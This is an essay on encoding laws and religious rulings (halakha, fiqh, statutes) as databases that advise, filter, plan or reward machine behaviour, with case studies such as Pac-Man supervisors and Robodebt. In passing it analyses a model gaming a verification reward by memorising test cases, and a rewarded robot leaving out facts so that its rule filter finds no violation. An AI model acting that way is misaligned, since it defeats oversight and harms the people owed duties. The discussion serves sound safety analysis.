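Once someone has entered the facts, the database can produce a verdict such as `must_return(ben, bicycle, anna)`. The verdict's effect depends on the role the developers give the database. Suppose Ben owns a household robot that looks after his garage.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | In Ben's garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a person | A question and the facts | A verdict with its derivation | Ben reads that he must return the bicycle, and decides what to do |
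| Filter on proposed actions | The situation and the robot's possible next actions | The actions that break no rule | The robot may not hand the bicycle to Carl |
| Constraint on planning | A plan, or a model of where actions lead | A plan that meets the duties | The robot's week includes a trip to Anna's house |
| Reward signal in training | What the robot did in a practice run | A score | The robot loses points for each thing it fails to return |

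Ben can ignore an adviser's verdict if it is absurd. A filter works without him but checks only one action at a time, which suits prohibitions better than duties. Article 12 sets no deadline for returning the bicycle, so the robot may sweep the floor instead at any given moment, and a filter could let it postpone the return indefinitely. A planner can detect that the week's plan includes no trip to Anna's house. A reward signal acts only during training, so nothing checks the robot's actions afterwards unless the developers also keep a filter.

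### Al-Ghasali

*Al-Ghasali* (Abdelwahab, 2026) describes a program that advises on Islamic law. It starts from a complete table of rulings and compiles the extracted rules into a finite-state machine, like the one in Abdelwahab's earlier wudu prototype. Each state corresponds to one row of the table, and the program works out in advance which states make an act valid. The user presses buttons for events such as losing water, and each press moves the machine to another state. When the user presses the button for the main act, such as prayer, the program looks up the current state and gives the verdict.

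Some rulings depend on the order of events, so Abdelwahab adds a concept for "order kept". His example treats an ablution as invalid under Shafi'i law if the person washes the left arm before the right. This rule is wrong, because Shafi'i jurists require washing the face before the arms but only recommend starting with the right arm. The mechanism works, but a machine using this rule would reject an ablution that the school accepts, even though the paper's theorems would still hold.

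A language model then puts the verdict into words. To stop it from inventing a ruling, the program builds a small grammar from the record of the session and blocks every word that the grammar does not allow. In the paper's example, the grammar allows only one sentence, which states that the user's tayammum is valid because water is absent and dust is present. A template with blanks would therefore work as well as the model.

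Abdelwahab argues that the text therefore cannot contain a ruling, condition or cause that is missing from the record. This guarantee covers only the wording. It assumes that the rules are right, that the user pressed the right buttons and that the chapter is closed. He defends the last assumption for worship by arguing that no jurist can invent a new kind of prayer, and that jurists fit new circumstances, such as space travel, into existing categories. The rabbis' debate about electricity shows how much people can disagree about where a new circumstance fits.

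The grammar also excludes words such as "but", "however" and "not", so that the model cannot call a ruling valid and then undermine it. The drawback is that the model also cannot mention dissenting opinions, such as that Ata ibn Abi Rabah would have refused tayammum to an ill man who has water.

The prototype sends the record of a session to a language model, GLM-4.6, and displays the model's explanation. The paper reports no user trials and no measurements of how well the word-blocking works.

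### Asking a language model directly

A user could also skip the database and ask a language model. Researchers have tested this on Islamic inheritance. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) traces the use of computers in this field back to expert systems that calculated basic shares before language models existed.

 

*QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, 2025) describes a contest with multiple-choice questions at several levels of difficulty, in which 18 teams reached the final test. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) describes the entry that came third on inheritance. It took the majority answer of Gemini Flash 2.5, Gemini Pro 2.5 and o3, and reached up to 92.7 per cent accuracy. Newer models may do better.

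Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a model's ability. If a man leaves a wife, two daughters and both parents, a model that failed to reduce the shares would distribute 27/24 of the estate. On a test, it could try again if no option matched its answer, but an executor has no list of options to check against.

The next edition therefore asked for complete solutions. The test ran from 10 to 15 March 2026, according to the contest's website (QIAS 2026, 2025). Mouhoub and Bouchekif (2026), in *Which Models Perform Better in Inheritance Reasoning?*, gave commercial and open-source models the same kind of prompt and found the commercial ones clearly more reliable.

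Some entrants combined a model with ordinary software. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes a system that used 100,000 cases generated by a symbolic program and checked the model's output with fixed rules. This division of labour also makes sense for a database of rulings. The model can identify the heirs from a description of the family, and the program can calculate their shares. Unlike a vote among three models, the program can also show which rule produced each share.

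### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested the filter role on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player clears a maze of food pellets while avoiding two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are temporarily "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. The team trained a program by reinforcement learning (trial and error with the score as the reward) and then forbade it to eat ghosts.

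Before each move, a supervisor turns the positions on the board into facts and passes them to a theorem prover for a defeasible deontic logic. "Eat" is not one of the moves, so further rules define it. Moving north, for example, counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and could reach the same square. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the trained program picks the best of the rest. The prover needed about a millisecond on average. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games:

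| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Do not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Also avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Also avoid the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

Under the basic rule, Pac-Man scored fewer points but won almost as often. It still ate a few ghosts, nearly always because two of them had trapped it and every available move counted as eating one. The supervisor then scores each move by the number of rules it satisfies minus the number it breaks. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the Mīmāṃsā author Kumārila, who preferred the command that conflicts with the fewest others. This method gives every rule equal weight, so it would treat two parking offences as worse than one assault.

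The stricter rules show how a filter can impair a system trained without it. The widest ban made some of the food unreachable, so Pac-Man could not win. Pac-Man could win under the narrower ban, but the trained program kept ranking highest the moves that the supervisor blocked. Sometimes the next-ranked move was to stand still, which could let a ghost catch Pac-Man.

### Rules in planning and training

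Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, compares this to a self-driving car that learns only at the gate that it may not use a private road. The car has to turn back, although it could have chosen another route from the start.

One remedy is to check the agent's whole strategy in advance. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents one algorithm that tests whether a strategy meets the agent's obligations and another that modifies the strategy if it does not. The paper illustrates the method on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks' decisions.

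Neufeld instead used the theorem prover during training, subtracting points whenever the program made a forbidden move. The test used a much smaller maze with one ghost:

| Use of the rule | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 0 |
| Penalty in training only | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The penalty taught the program to play well without eating ghosts, but only the filter reliably stopped it from eating them. The penalty also works badly once a duty has been broken. If Chisholm's Jones stays at home, he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, but the penalty would be the same whether he told them or not.

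*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extends penalties to neural networks and a larger maze. Networks trained under the ban on eating ghosts ate fewer than 0.01 per game, compared with about 3.7 without it.

When there are several rules, somebody has to set the size of the penalty for breaking each one. Ranking the rules strictly can fail badly, because a self-driving car that always puts avoiding collisions first will never drive. The team therefore let a large improvement on a minor rule outweigh a slight worsening on a major one. This requires specifying how much improvement on one rule offsets a given worsening on another, which a corpus of rulings will rarely do.

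According to the website AIhub, such penalties also require trial and error, and developers must retrain the system when a norm changes. With a filter, they can delete a repealed rule without retraining the system.

### Verified law as a reward signal

Heydari and Leowald propose using rewards differently, to train a language model to write the encodings. Their design has three layers. The model first translates legal text into a version of Catala extended to express duties, permissions, prohibitions and time. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks the translation. After the kernel has reached its conclusions, the model explains them in ordinary language but cannot change them.

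The kernel checks that the parts of the code fit together, that every input leads to a result, that no exceptions conflict and that stated constraints hold. In training, an encoding would earn full credit if it passed the kernel's basic check and a set of test cases, partial credit if it passed only the basic check, and no credit otherwise. The model would write several encodings of each passage, and training would favour those that scored above the average for that passage.

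Heydari and Leowald say they have not benchmarked this proposal. They are encouraged by results in mathematics, where models trained with proof checkers have solved Olympiad problems. But in mathematics, a model can be rewarded for proving a statement that people have already fixed. Here the model would also write the statement, so it could receive full reward for proving the wrong one.

Heydari and Leowald use German deadlines as an example. If a letter arrives on 10 March and starts a one-month period, the German Civil Code ends the period on 10 April. Heydari and Leowald summarise the rule as ending the period on the day that corresponds to the one before the trigger, which, taken literally, gives 9 April. Their constraints require that the deadline never falls before the triggering event, and that adjusting for weekends and holidays never moves it earlier. The wrong date satisfies both,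 so only a test case with the right answer would lower the score. If the test cases contained the same mistake, training would push the model away from the correct rule.

Heydari and Leowald argue that a model cannot game this reward, because the kernel never certifies an invalid output. But a program that only stored the answers to the test cases could pass them all. Heydari and Leowald also propose scoring how faithfully each encoding translates back into the source text. If a language model does that scoring, the reward again depends on the kind of fallible judge that the kernel was meant to replace.

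### When no rule applies

Every role needs a default for cases the rules do not cover. The Pac-Man supervisor permits whatever no rule forbids, while Al-Ghasali rules an act invalid unless the current state is on its list of valid states. Catala returns an "empty" result, which Heydari and Leowald read as a sign of a gap in the statute. A developer could pass such cases to a person.

| Default | How it can fail |
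|---|---|
| Permit | A robot blocks a wheelchair user's path because nobody has encoded a rule about pavements |
| Forbid | A robot does not call an ambulance because no ruling mentions telephones |
| Refer to a person | A car cannot wait for an answer, and a tired reviewer approves everything |

Forbidding any action that no rule covers also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If Anna's sister asks for the bicycle, no rule covers either handing it over or keeping it, so a machine that forbade both would have no option left.

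Whether a machine can refer questions to people depends on how many it must refer. If a service receives 10,000 questions a day and the rules don't cover 5 per cent of them, people must answer 500. At six minutes each, that takes 50 hours of work every day.

A tradition may supply its own default. Muslim jurists, for example, commonly presume that everyday dealings are permitted unless a text forbids them, but that new acts of worship are forbidden unless a text supports them. An encoder could record both presumptions as interpretive premises, but the program still could not distinguish a case the tradition does not address from one whose ruling nobody has encoded yet.

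### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an automated process applies a rule that the law does not contain. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared people's annual income in tax office records with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not supply an explanation or old payslips, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and demand repayment. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In July 2023, a Royal Commission reported that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

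Suppose Ruby earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all. She then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. In a simplified version of the real formula, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Averaging Ruby's earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives her an income of A$1,000 in each, which would cut her benefit by A$450 a fortnight. The system would bill her 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

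When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

In a database of the kind described here, the averaging rule would need an entry:

`income_in(P, F, X) if annual_income(P, Y) and X = Y / 26`

P is the person, F the fortnight, Y the annual income and X the amount assigned to the fortnight. No passage of the Act supported using this rule to establish such debts. If the encoder had left the source field empty, the checker would have rejected the entry. The alternative was to add a premise such as "people earn the same amount every fortnight", which a lawyer reading the entry could have spotted at once.

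A source link would have been less useful against other failures. The scheme left people to disprove debts by finding payslips that were sometimes years old. That practice also needed a legal basis, but developers could have put it in the software that sent the letters, outside the database. A link to the Act also would not have revealed that the system had counted the same wages twice when an employer's name appeared under two spellings.

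Some officials also knew about the legal problem. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against debts based on it. The department did not appeal, but it continued the practice. Those rulings were not public, so most people who received a demand could not find out about them. A published database might have shown Ruby that the rule behind her debt had no source, and given her lawyer something to take to court.

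## Whether law and scripture are a sound moral standard for machines

Deriving a ruling from its source text cannot establish that the ruling is worth following. If the Australian parliament had enacted the averaging rule behind Robodebt, a database entry for it could have passed every check. Ruby would then have legally owed the money, but charging her would have been just as unfair.

### The case for existing rulings

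A developer who writes moral rules from scratch has to imagine the situations a machine will meet. Judges and jurists instead ruled on situations that people brought to them, often with two sides arguing for opposite outcomes. Boeglin (2026) adds in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that courts cannot leave a question open. Philosophers can keep debating whether someone may divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, but a court hearing such a case must decide.

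Boeglin's main example is an assistant that books hotel rooms. Existing law rules out getting a cheaper rate by blackmailing the hotelier or hacking the booking system, even if the user wouldn't mind, so the assistant's developers don't have to think of either tactic themselves.

Rulings also come from outside the development team. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) compares law with other sources from which a machine might learn what people value, such as surveys, people's labels for "ethical" situations, and the developers' own beliefs. Democratic legislation is an authoritative procedure for turning conflicting preferences into one answer, which the other sources lack. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power, but considers it the most legitimate available record of a society's values.

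People can also read the rules, challenge them in court and vote to change them. Nay points out that if law informed powerful AI systems, taking part in politics to improve the law would matter even more.

Neither Nay nor Boeglin is arguing for a database of encoded rulings. Nay wants models to learn from legal texts and methods. He argues that nobody can write if-then rules in advance that provably make an AI system behave well, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee everything that might happen between them. Boeglin thinks developers could hard-code a few areas, such as parts of tax and property law, and would leave the rest to machine learning. Their arguments support the two designs to different degrees:

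| Argument | For a formal database | For training on legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings record experience of real cases | Only for cases that somebody has encoded | Strong, because judgments also contain the reasoning |
| Recognised procedures produce them | Strong, because each entry names its authority and date | Weaker, because the model also absorbs repealed laws and losing arguments |
| People can inspect and amend them | Strong | Weak, because no single part of the model corresponds to a rule |
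| Courts supply many examples to learn from | Useful mainly for testing | Strong |

Boeglin expects law to be easier to learn than ethics because lawyers agree more about what is legal than people do about what is right. As evidence, he says that over 90 per cent of US trial-court decisions survive appeal. This figure probably overstates the agreement, since appeal courts defer to the trial judge on many questions and may uphold a decision they would not have made.

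### Lawful wrongs

Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, warned that a person could obey every rule of the Torah and still be a scoundrel, for instance by gorging on permitted food and wine. Secular law leaves even more room for bad behavior, since it generally lets people lie to their friends and ignore a dying parent.

Boeglin accepts that law is much clearer about what it forbids than about how to choose among the options it leaves open. He replies that AI systems will usually act on someone's behalf, and that person can supply the missing values or answer a question. The system's behavior then depends heavily on who that person is. For example, an assistant that defers to its user will write a cruel but lawful letter to his sister if he asks for one.

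Boeglin also suggests looking beyond a law's wording to its purpose. An age limit of 18 gives courts an exact cutoff, but the reason for the limit does not disappear the moment someone turns 18. A lawyer can take account of that, and perhaps a language model can too. An encoded condition such as `age(P, N) and N >= 18` records the limit but not the reason for it.

Law has also required wrongs. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 commanded citizens to help federal officers capture people who had escaped from slavery. An encoder could have entered it like this:

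`must_help_capture(P, F) if citizen(P) and fugitive(F) and officer_calls_on(P, F)`

Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1859, so its database entry would have had valid source and authority fields.

Boeglin answers objections of this kind by arguing that people should reform a bad law for everybody instead of giving machines different rules. This seems right for a clumsy tax provision, but it overlooks how far disobedience limited the harm done by the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Neighbours hid fugitives, crowds freed some from custody, and some juries refused to convict the rescuers. Machines that always complied could make a bad law more effective than human officials did.

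Developers could limit the damage by taking only prohibitions from the corpus. The machine would then avoid what the law forbids without having to do what the law requires, so it would not join the hunt. It would still not hide anybody, because the Act forbade that, and it would no longer have a duty to return Anna's bicycle.

### Rulings from another age

Nobody can repeal a verse of scripture the way Congress repealed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1864. The ruling on zihar, for example, presupposes that a husband can find a slave to free, but every country has since abolished slavery, most recently Mauritania in 1981. If an encoder enters the classical rules on buying and owning slaves, they will have no effect until somebody enters a fact such as `slave(S)`.

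In 2014 the militant group Islamic State enslaved Yazidi women in Iraq and cited classical rulings to justify it. More than 120 Muslim scholars answered in an open letter that a universal consensus had abolished slavery and that Islam forbids its return. If they are right, a database that included the classical rulings but not the later consensus would misrepresent Islamic tradition.

The rabbis dealt with some harsh verses by interpretation. Deuteronomy 21 prescribes stoning for a stubborn and rebellious son. The Talmud adds conditions, and Rabbi Judah required the boy's mother and father to be alike in voice, appearance and height. One opinion is that there has never been such a son and never will be. Someone who encoded only the verse would enter a rule requiring execution, but adding Rabbi Judah's conditions would make that rule apply to practically nobody.

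Both derivations could pass the checker. Rabbi Judah's condition is hard to explain unless he did not want anyone to carry out the sentence. If so, the ruling rests partly on a moral judgement that is not in the verse, and an encoder applying the tradition to a new harsh case would have to make such a judgement too.

### Choosing the corpus

Even if a tradition's rulings come from recognised procedures, a developer has to choose which tradition to use. Boeglin suggests that developers could tune AI systems to the law of each country, and notes that some governments already want systems that reflect their own values. He admits that some countries embrace discrimination by race, religion or sex, and worries about machines absorbing those values. But to leave such laws out, a developer needs a moral standard that does not come from them. International human rights law could supply one, though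 the developer would still be choosing to put a treaty ahead of a national statute.

Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral view. Somebody would still have to choose how much weight each view gets, and the result may be a view that nobody holds. For example, the average of a Sunni widow's inheritance of 24 gold coins and a Ja'fari widow's 27 is 25.5, which neither school prescribes.

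The anthropologist Webb Keane argues in the same article that the picture of religion as a rule book comes from scriptural religions, mainly the Abrahamic ones. Treating every religion as a source of extractable moral principles therefore favours some traditions and distorts others. A database would probably make this worse, because it can store only what a tradition states as rules. Halakha and fiqh could fill thousands of entries, while a tradition that teaches mainly through ritual or a teacher's example would barely appear.

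Every other moral standard for machines also involves a choice, and a database at least shows which one its developers made. In The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh says that if companies are explicit about the values they draw on, people have something to discuss and contest. An entry labelled "Shafi'i school" is explicit in this way. But because the developers chose which rulings to use, they cannot also claim to have kept their own opinions out of the machine.

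### Obeying without caring

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because courts can make him pay or send him to prison. Boeglin discusses an essay by Bryan Casey, who predicts that firms will design robots to behave like this man, minimising liability instead of acting well. Boeglin thinks Casey goes too far, but some of Boeglin's own advice is rather close to what Casey predicts. Nobody can obey all of the hundreds of thousands of legal provisions, so Boeglin suggests that AI systems could focus on laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce. An AI system following that advice in 1851 could easily have focused on obeying the Fugitive Slave Act, which required people who had escaped slavery to be returned to their enslavers.

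A filter can block a forbidden action even if the system behind it would not follow the rule on its own, but it depends on whoever enters the facts. Suppose Ben's robot is rewarded for keeping the garage full, and also reads his messages and turns them into facts. If it never records that Anna asked for her bicycle, no duty arises and the filter finds no violation. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because training could favour versions of the robot that overlooked such messages. The facts should therefore come from a separate program whose reward does not depend on the outcome.

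Some evidence suggests that an AI system can have a standard available and act on it more reliably after a prompt. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's experiment in which its language model, Claude, could call a tool during a task that returned a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude showed markedly lower rates of misaligned behaviour on several of the company's internal tests. Anthropic gives no figures and has not yet worked out how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. A database could deliver such reminders, but it would rely on a disposition the model already had.

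### Cases the rules do not fit

The Talmud tells of porters who broke a barrel of wine owned by their employer, Rabbah. Rabbah took their cloaks as compensation, but Rav, a leading rabbi of the third century, told him to give them back. Rabbah asked whether that was the law, and Rav said it was, quoting a verse from Proverbs about walking in the way of good people. The porters then complained that they were poor and hungry after working all day for nothing, and Rav told Rabbah to pay their wages too.

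Rav cited the verse without listing any conditions. An encoder could add an exception for poor porters, but a careless porter could then keep breaking barrels at the expense of an employer almost as poor as he was. An exception for poor employers would fix that, but the encoder would then have to decide how to treat an employer who is poor because he gambles.

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that this difficulty is general. However carefully people write down what a good person knows, applying the rules mechanically will sometimes strike that person as wrong. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches AI ethics, raised a similar objection in a 35-page critique he submitted to Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, he argues that nobody can reduce morality to a list of rules, and that Claude would need to exercise judgement within a framework of values.

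Nay faces the same problem and recommends legal standards, such as a fiduciary's duty to act in a client's interest, which people can extend to unforeseen situations. This avoids a long list of exceptions, but somebody still has to judge what the standard requires in each case.

If McDowell is right, no database can be a complete moral standard. It could still be a useful partial one, since encoding a ban on poisoning people does not require a full account of kindness. Developers could also have the machine refer hard cases to someone like Rav, but it would first have to recognise which cases are hard. In Rabbah's case, the rule about broken barrels would have given it no reason to ask whether the porters had eaten.

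### When the rules come from God

A believer may think a ruling from scripture needs no further defence. According to divine command theory, an act is obligatory because God commands it. If the theory is true, an accurate encoding of God's commands would be the correct moral standard, not just a helpful one.

The classic objection comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. If God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, something other than the command makes it wrong, and scripture is at best a reliable guide to that. If cruelty is wrong only because God forbids it, God could have made it a duty by commanding it. The philosopher Robert Adams tried to avoid this second result by tying wrongness to the commands of a loving God, who would not command cruelty for its own sake, but this makes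 the standard depend on love as well as on commands.

Muslim theologians had a similar dispute. The Mu'tazilites held that reason can tell that injustice is wrong without revelation, while the Ash'arites held that acts have no moral status until God gives them one. This dispute affects how jurists should review a database. A Mu'tazilite could treat a plainly unjust verdict as evidence of a mistake in the encoding, but a strict Ash'arite would have to find the mistake in the reading of the texts.

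In a chapter of the 2012 book *Robot Ethics*, Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor present a logic for robots based on divine command theory. It builds on later work by Chisholm, in which one fact can require another and further facts can override the requirement. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch requires you to go, unless you pass a drowning child on the way. Philip Quinn had adapted this logic to God's commands, which nothing can override. Roughly, with C(p) for "God commands that p":

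`for every further fact q: (C(p) and q) requires p`

Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, remarks that the chapter shows no religious reasoning. Such reasoning would come before the logic, because somebody first has to establish C(p) from a text using the usual interpretive premises. Since nothing can override C(p), a misreading would do more harm than in an ordinary database. If an encoder mistook the advice about immersing a fly for a divine command, the robot could not leave the fly even to help the drowning child.

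Kant made a related point about the story in Genesis where God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son. Kant wrote that Abraham should have replied that he was certain he ought not to kill his son but not certain that the voice was God's. Someone who encodes rulings has similar reasons for doubt when a derivation from them reaches a terrible conclusion.

### People outside the tradition

A religious database can be useful to people who do not share the religion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz observed that a Catholic who is an expert in rabbinic law can tell a Jewish friend what that law requires without accepting it. Similarly, a hospital's booking program could use a database of halakha to avoid offering an observant Jewish patient an appointment on the Sabbath. The output would need a label such as "according to Orthodox halakha" so that nobody mistook it for advice to everyone.

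The position is different when a machine's decision affects someone who never accepted the tradition. Nevins, an American Conservative rabbi, sketches a "halakhic algorithm" for self-driving cars:

1. If there is a risk of collision, the car tries to avoid danger to everyone in the area.
2. If it cannot avoid a collision, it tries to avoid death or severe injury, even at the cost of damage to property.
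3. If it cannot avoid a risk of death, it gives priority to its own occupants. It brakes or changes lanes to protect a pedestrian, but does not swerve off the road unless the risk to the occupants is small.

The priority for occupants comes from Rabbi Akiva's ruling about two travellers with a single canteen of water. If they share it, both will die, but if one drinks it all, he may reach safety. Rabbi Akiva held that the traveller with the canteen may drink, because your own life comes first. Nevins balances this against a ruling by Rava, who told a man threatened with death that he must not save himself by killing somebody else, because he could not know that his own blood was "redder", meaning that his life was worth more.

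The first ruling does not fit cars very well, because a traveller who drinks the water fails to save his companion, while a car that stays on the road runs the pedestrian over. Nevins also relies on a later ruling that fits better, which says that people may save themselves even if the harm then falls on somebody else. But a pedestrian who isn't Jewish has no reason to accept a greater risk of death because of these rulings.

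The car's developers would have to give her a reason that does not depend on the tradition. They might argue that nobody would buy a car that sacrifices its passengers, and that fewer people will die if self-driving cars replace human drivers. If this argument is good, it holds without Rabbi Akiva's ruling. The rulings are still useful to her as arguments, because the two cases show the difference between killing someone and failing to save them. Nevins hopes that Judaism will contribute to the general discussion of machine ethics, as it has to bioethics.

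Nevins also wants machines to consult people about any life-or-death decision unless the delay would endanger life, as it nearly always would in a car crash.

### Whether a correct answer is a ruling

Believers might deny that a database had issued a ruling even if it gave exactly the answer that a competent rabbi or mufti would have given, just as a law student does not decide a case by correctly predicting the judgment.

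In a famous story in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer's colleagues had outvoted him on whether an oven was ritually pure. He called on miracles, and finally a voice from heaven, to support him. Rabbi Joshua replied with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven", and the majority's decision stood.

In *Halakhic Ruling by AI* (2025), an exchange on Rabbi Michael Abraham's website, a reader asks whether this principle excludes machine rulings on new questions. Abraham, who also helped to model the kal va-homer, answers that the machine imitates human judgement and so rules as a human would have. When another reader asks why he should set aside his own view for the machine's, Abraham asks who told him to do so.

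This suggests that he sees the machine as an adviser. His first answer works best where rabbis already agree, because there was no single human judgement to imitate on a question like the electric switch. The second reader also asks whether a religious court would count a machine's opinion among its votes, and assumes that it would not. Abraham does not address this, but there is a practical reason to agree with the reader. If machines could vote, their owners could add copies until the machines outvoted the rabbis.

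Nevins's responsum, which the Conservative movement's law committee approved by 18 votes to none, is about machines that act for Jews rather than machines that issue rulings, but its treatment of agency suggests how rabbis and machines could divide the work of ruling. Food placed at a distance can extend the area in which a Jew may walk on the Sabbath. The Talmud allows an elephant or a monkey to carry the food there if the sender watches and a qualified person receives it. Nevins infers that a robot might carry out the middle part of a ritual task if a person with the religious duty both starts and finishes it. Similarly, a rabbi could put a question to the database, check the answer it derives, and issue that answer under the rabbi's own name.

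Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, a state body that issues fatwas, takes a similar position on authority. In its *From Doha Egypt’s Mufti Calls for Fatwa Code of Ethics*, Grand Mufti Nazir Ayyad says that only qualified scholars should issue fatwas. Dar al-Ifta's August 2025 conference drew delegations from more than 80 countries. Its *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* reports that the closing statement called for muftis with both deep scholarship and advanced technical skills.

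In January 2026 Dar al-Ifta also forbade relying entirely on tools such as ChatGPT to interpret the Qur'an, because this exposes the text to conjecture and inaccuracy (Aaj News, *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible*, 2026). Ayyad gave a further reason, that interpretation belongs to people with the recognised tools and methods for it (Ata, *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*). Better software could meet the objection about accuracy, but not the one about who is qualified.

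A database of rulings that jurists had derived and approved would escape part of this criticism, because it would resemble a printed collection of fatwas more than a chatbot. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from the Malaysian university UMK, likewise accepts AI as a support for scholars' research but not as a replacement for the mufti's authority. Al-Ghasali is harder to place because its output, that a particular user's tayammum is valid, looks much like a personal fatwa, which Ayyad wants scholars to distinguish from a public one.

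Although there is no agreement on whether law and scripture are a sound moral standard for machines, *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jana, 2026) reports that Muslims increasingly ask chatbots questions they once reserved for scholars. Governments have experimented too. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that Egypt announced an AI-enhanced fatwa system in January 2020 and that the United Arab Emirates abandoned its Virtual Ifta programme within two years.

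American textualists hold that a statute means what its words ordinarily mean, whatever the judge thinks would be best. If they are right, it should not matter who interprets the words as long as the interpretation is accurate, and a sufficiently good machine could decide cases. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, has taken a small step in this direction. Boeglin describes how Newsom used ChatGPT to help decide whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline, though he still wrote the opinion himself.

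Accuracy alone, however, would not give a machine the right to decide. The losing party has to obey the court because the constitution gives its judges that power, even if a professor reads statutes better. The story of the oven goes furthest in putting authority above accuracy, since the rabbis' reading prevails even against the author of the text. A machine's accuracy is also uncertain. Boeglin cites research by Jonathan Choi that found AI systems inconsistent as judges.

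### Consulting religious thinkers

Anthropic drew on religious traditions in 2026 without encoding their rulings. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that about 15 religious thinkers met the company in late March, and that a late April meeting included participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Sikhism and other traditions. By May, Anthropic had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude, Forgetting Us* reports more than a dozen meetings.

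Anthropic consulted people from these traditions partly to improve the written principles it uses to train Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) aims to give the model the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave well. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who took part, told Scientific American that the company had realised it could not write a regulation for every case. It therefore tries to shape a general disposition, and asks people from the traditions how good character forms. It does not want to align Claude with any one of their worldviews.

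This approach suits the porters' case better than a database, because a model with the right disposition might take their hunger into account. But the model's advice would be much harder to trace. If Claude told an employer to return the cloaks, nobody could tell whether the advice came from a rabbi at one of the meetings, a sentence in the constitution or the Talmud in its training data.

Participants have defended the meetings. Green thinks the company is sincere, and Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune that she was impressed by how rigorously its staff engaged with religion. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that sincerity is the right test and would look at what companies do and the incentives their business creates.

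Also, no procedure requires Anthropic to act on what it hears. Green recalls that people at his meeting wondered what to do with the information. A town council changes the law when it amends Article 12, but if Navon sends Anthropic 35 pages of criticism, the company decides whether to revise anything.
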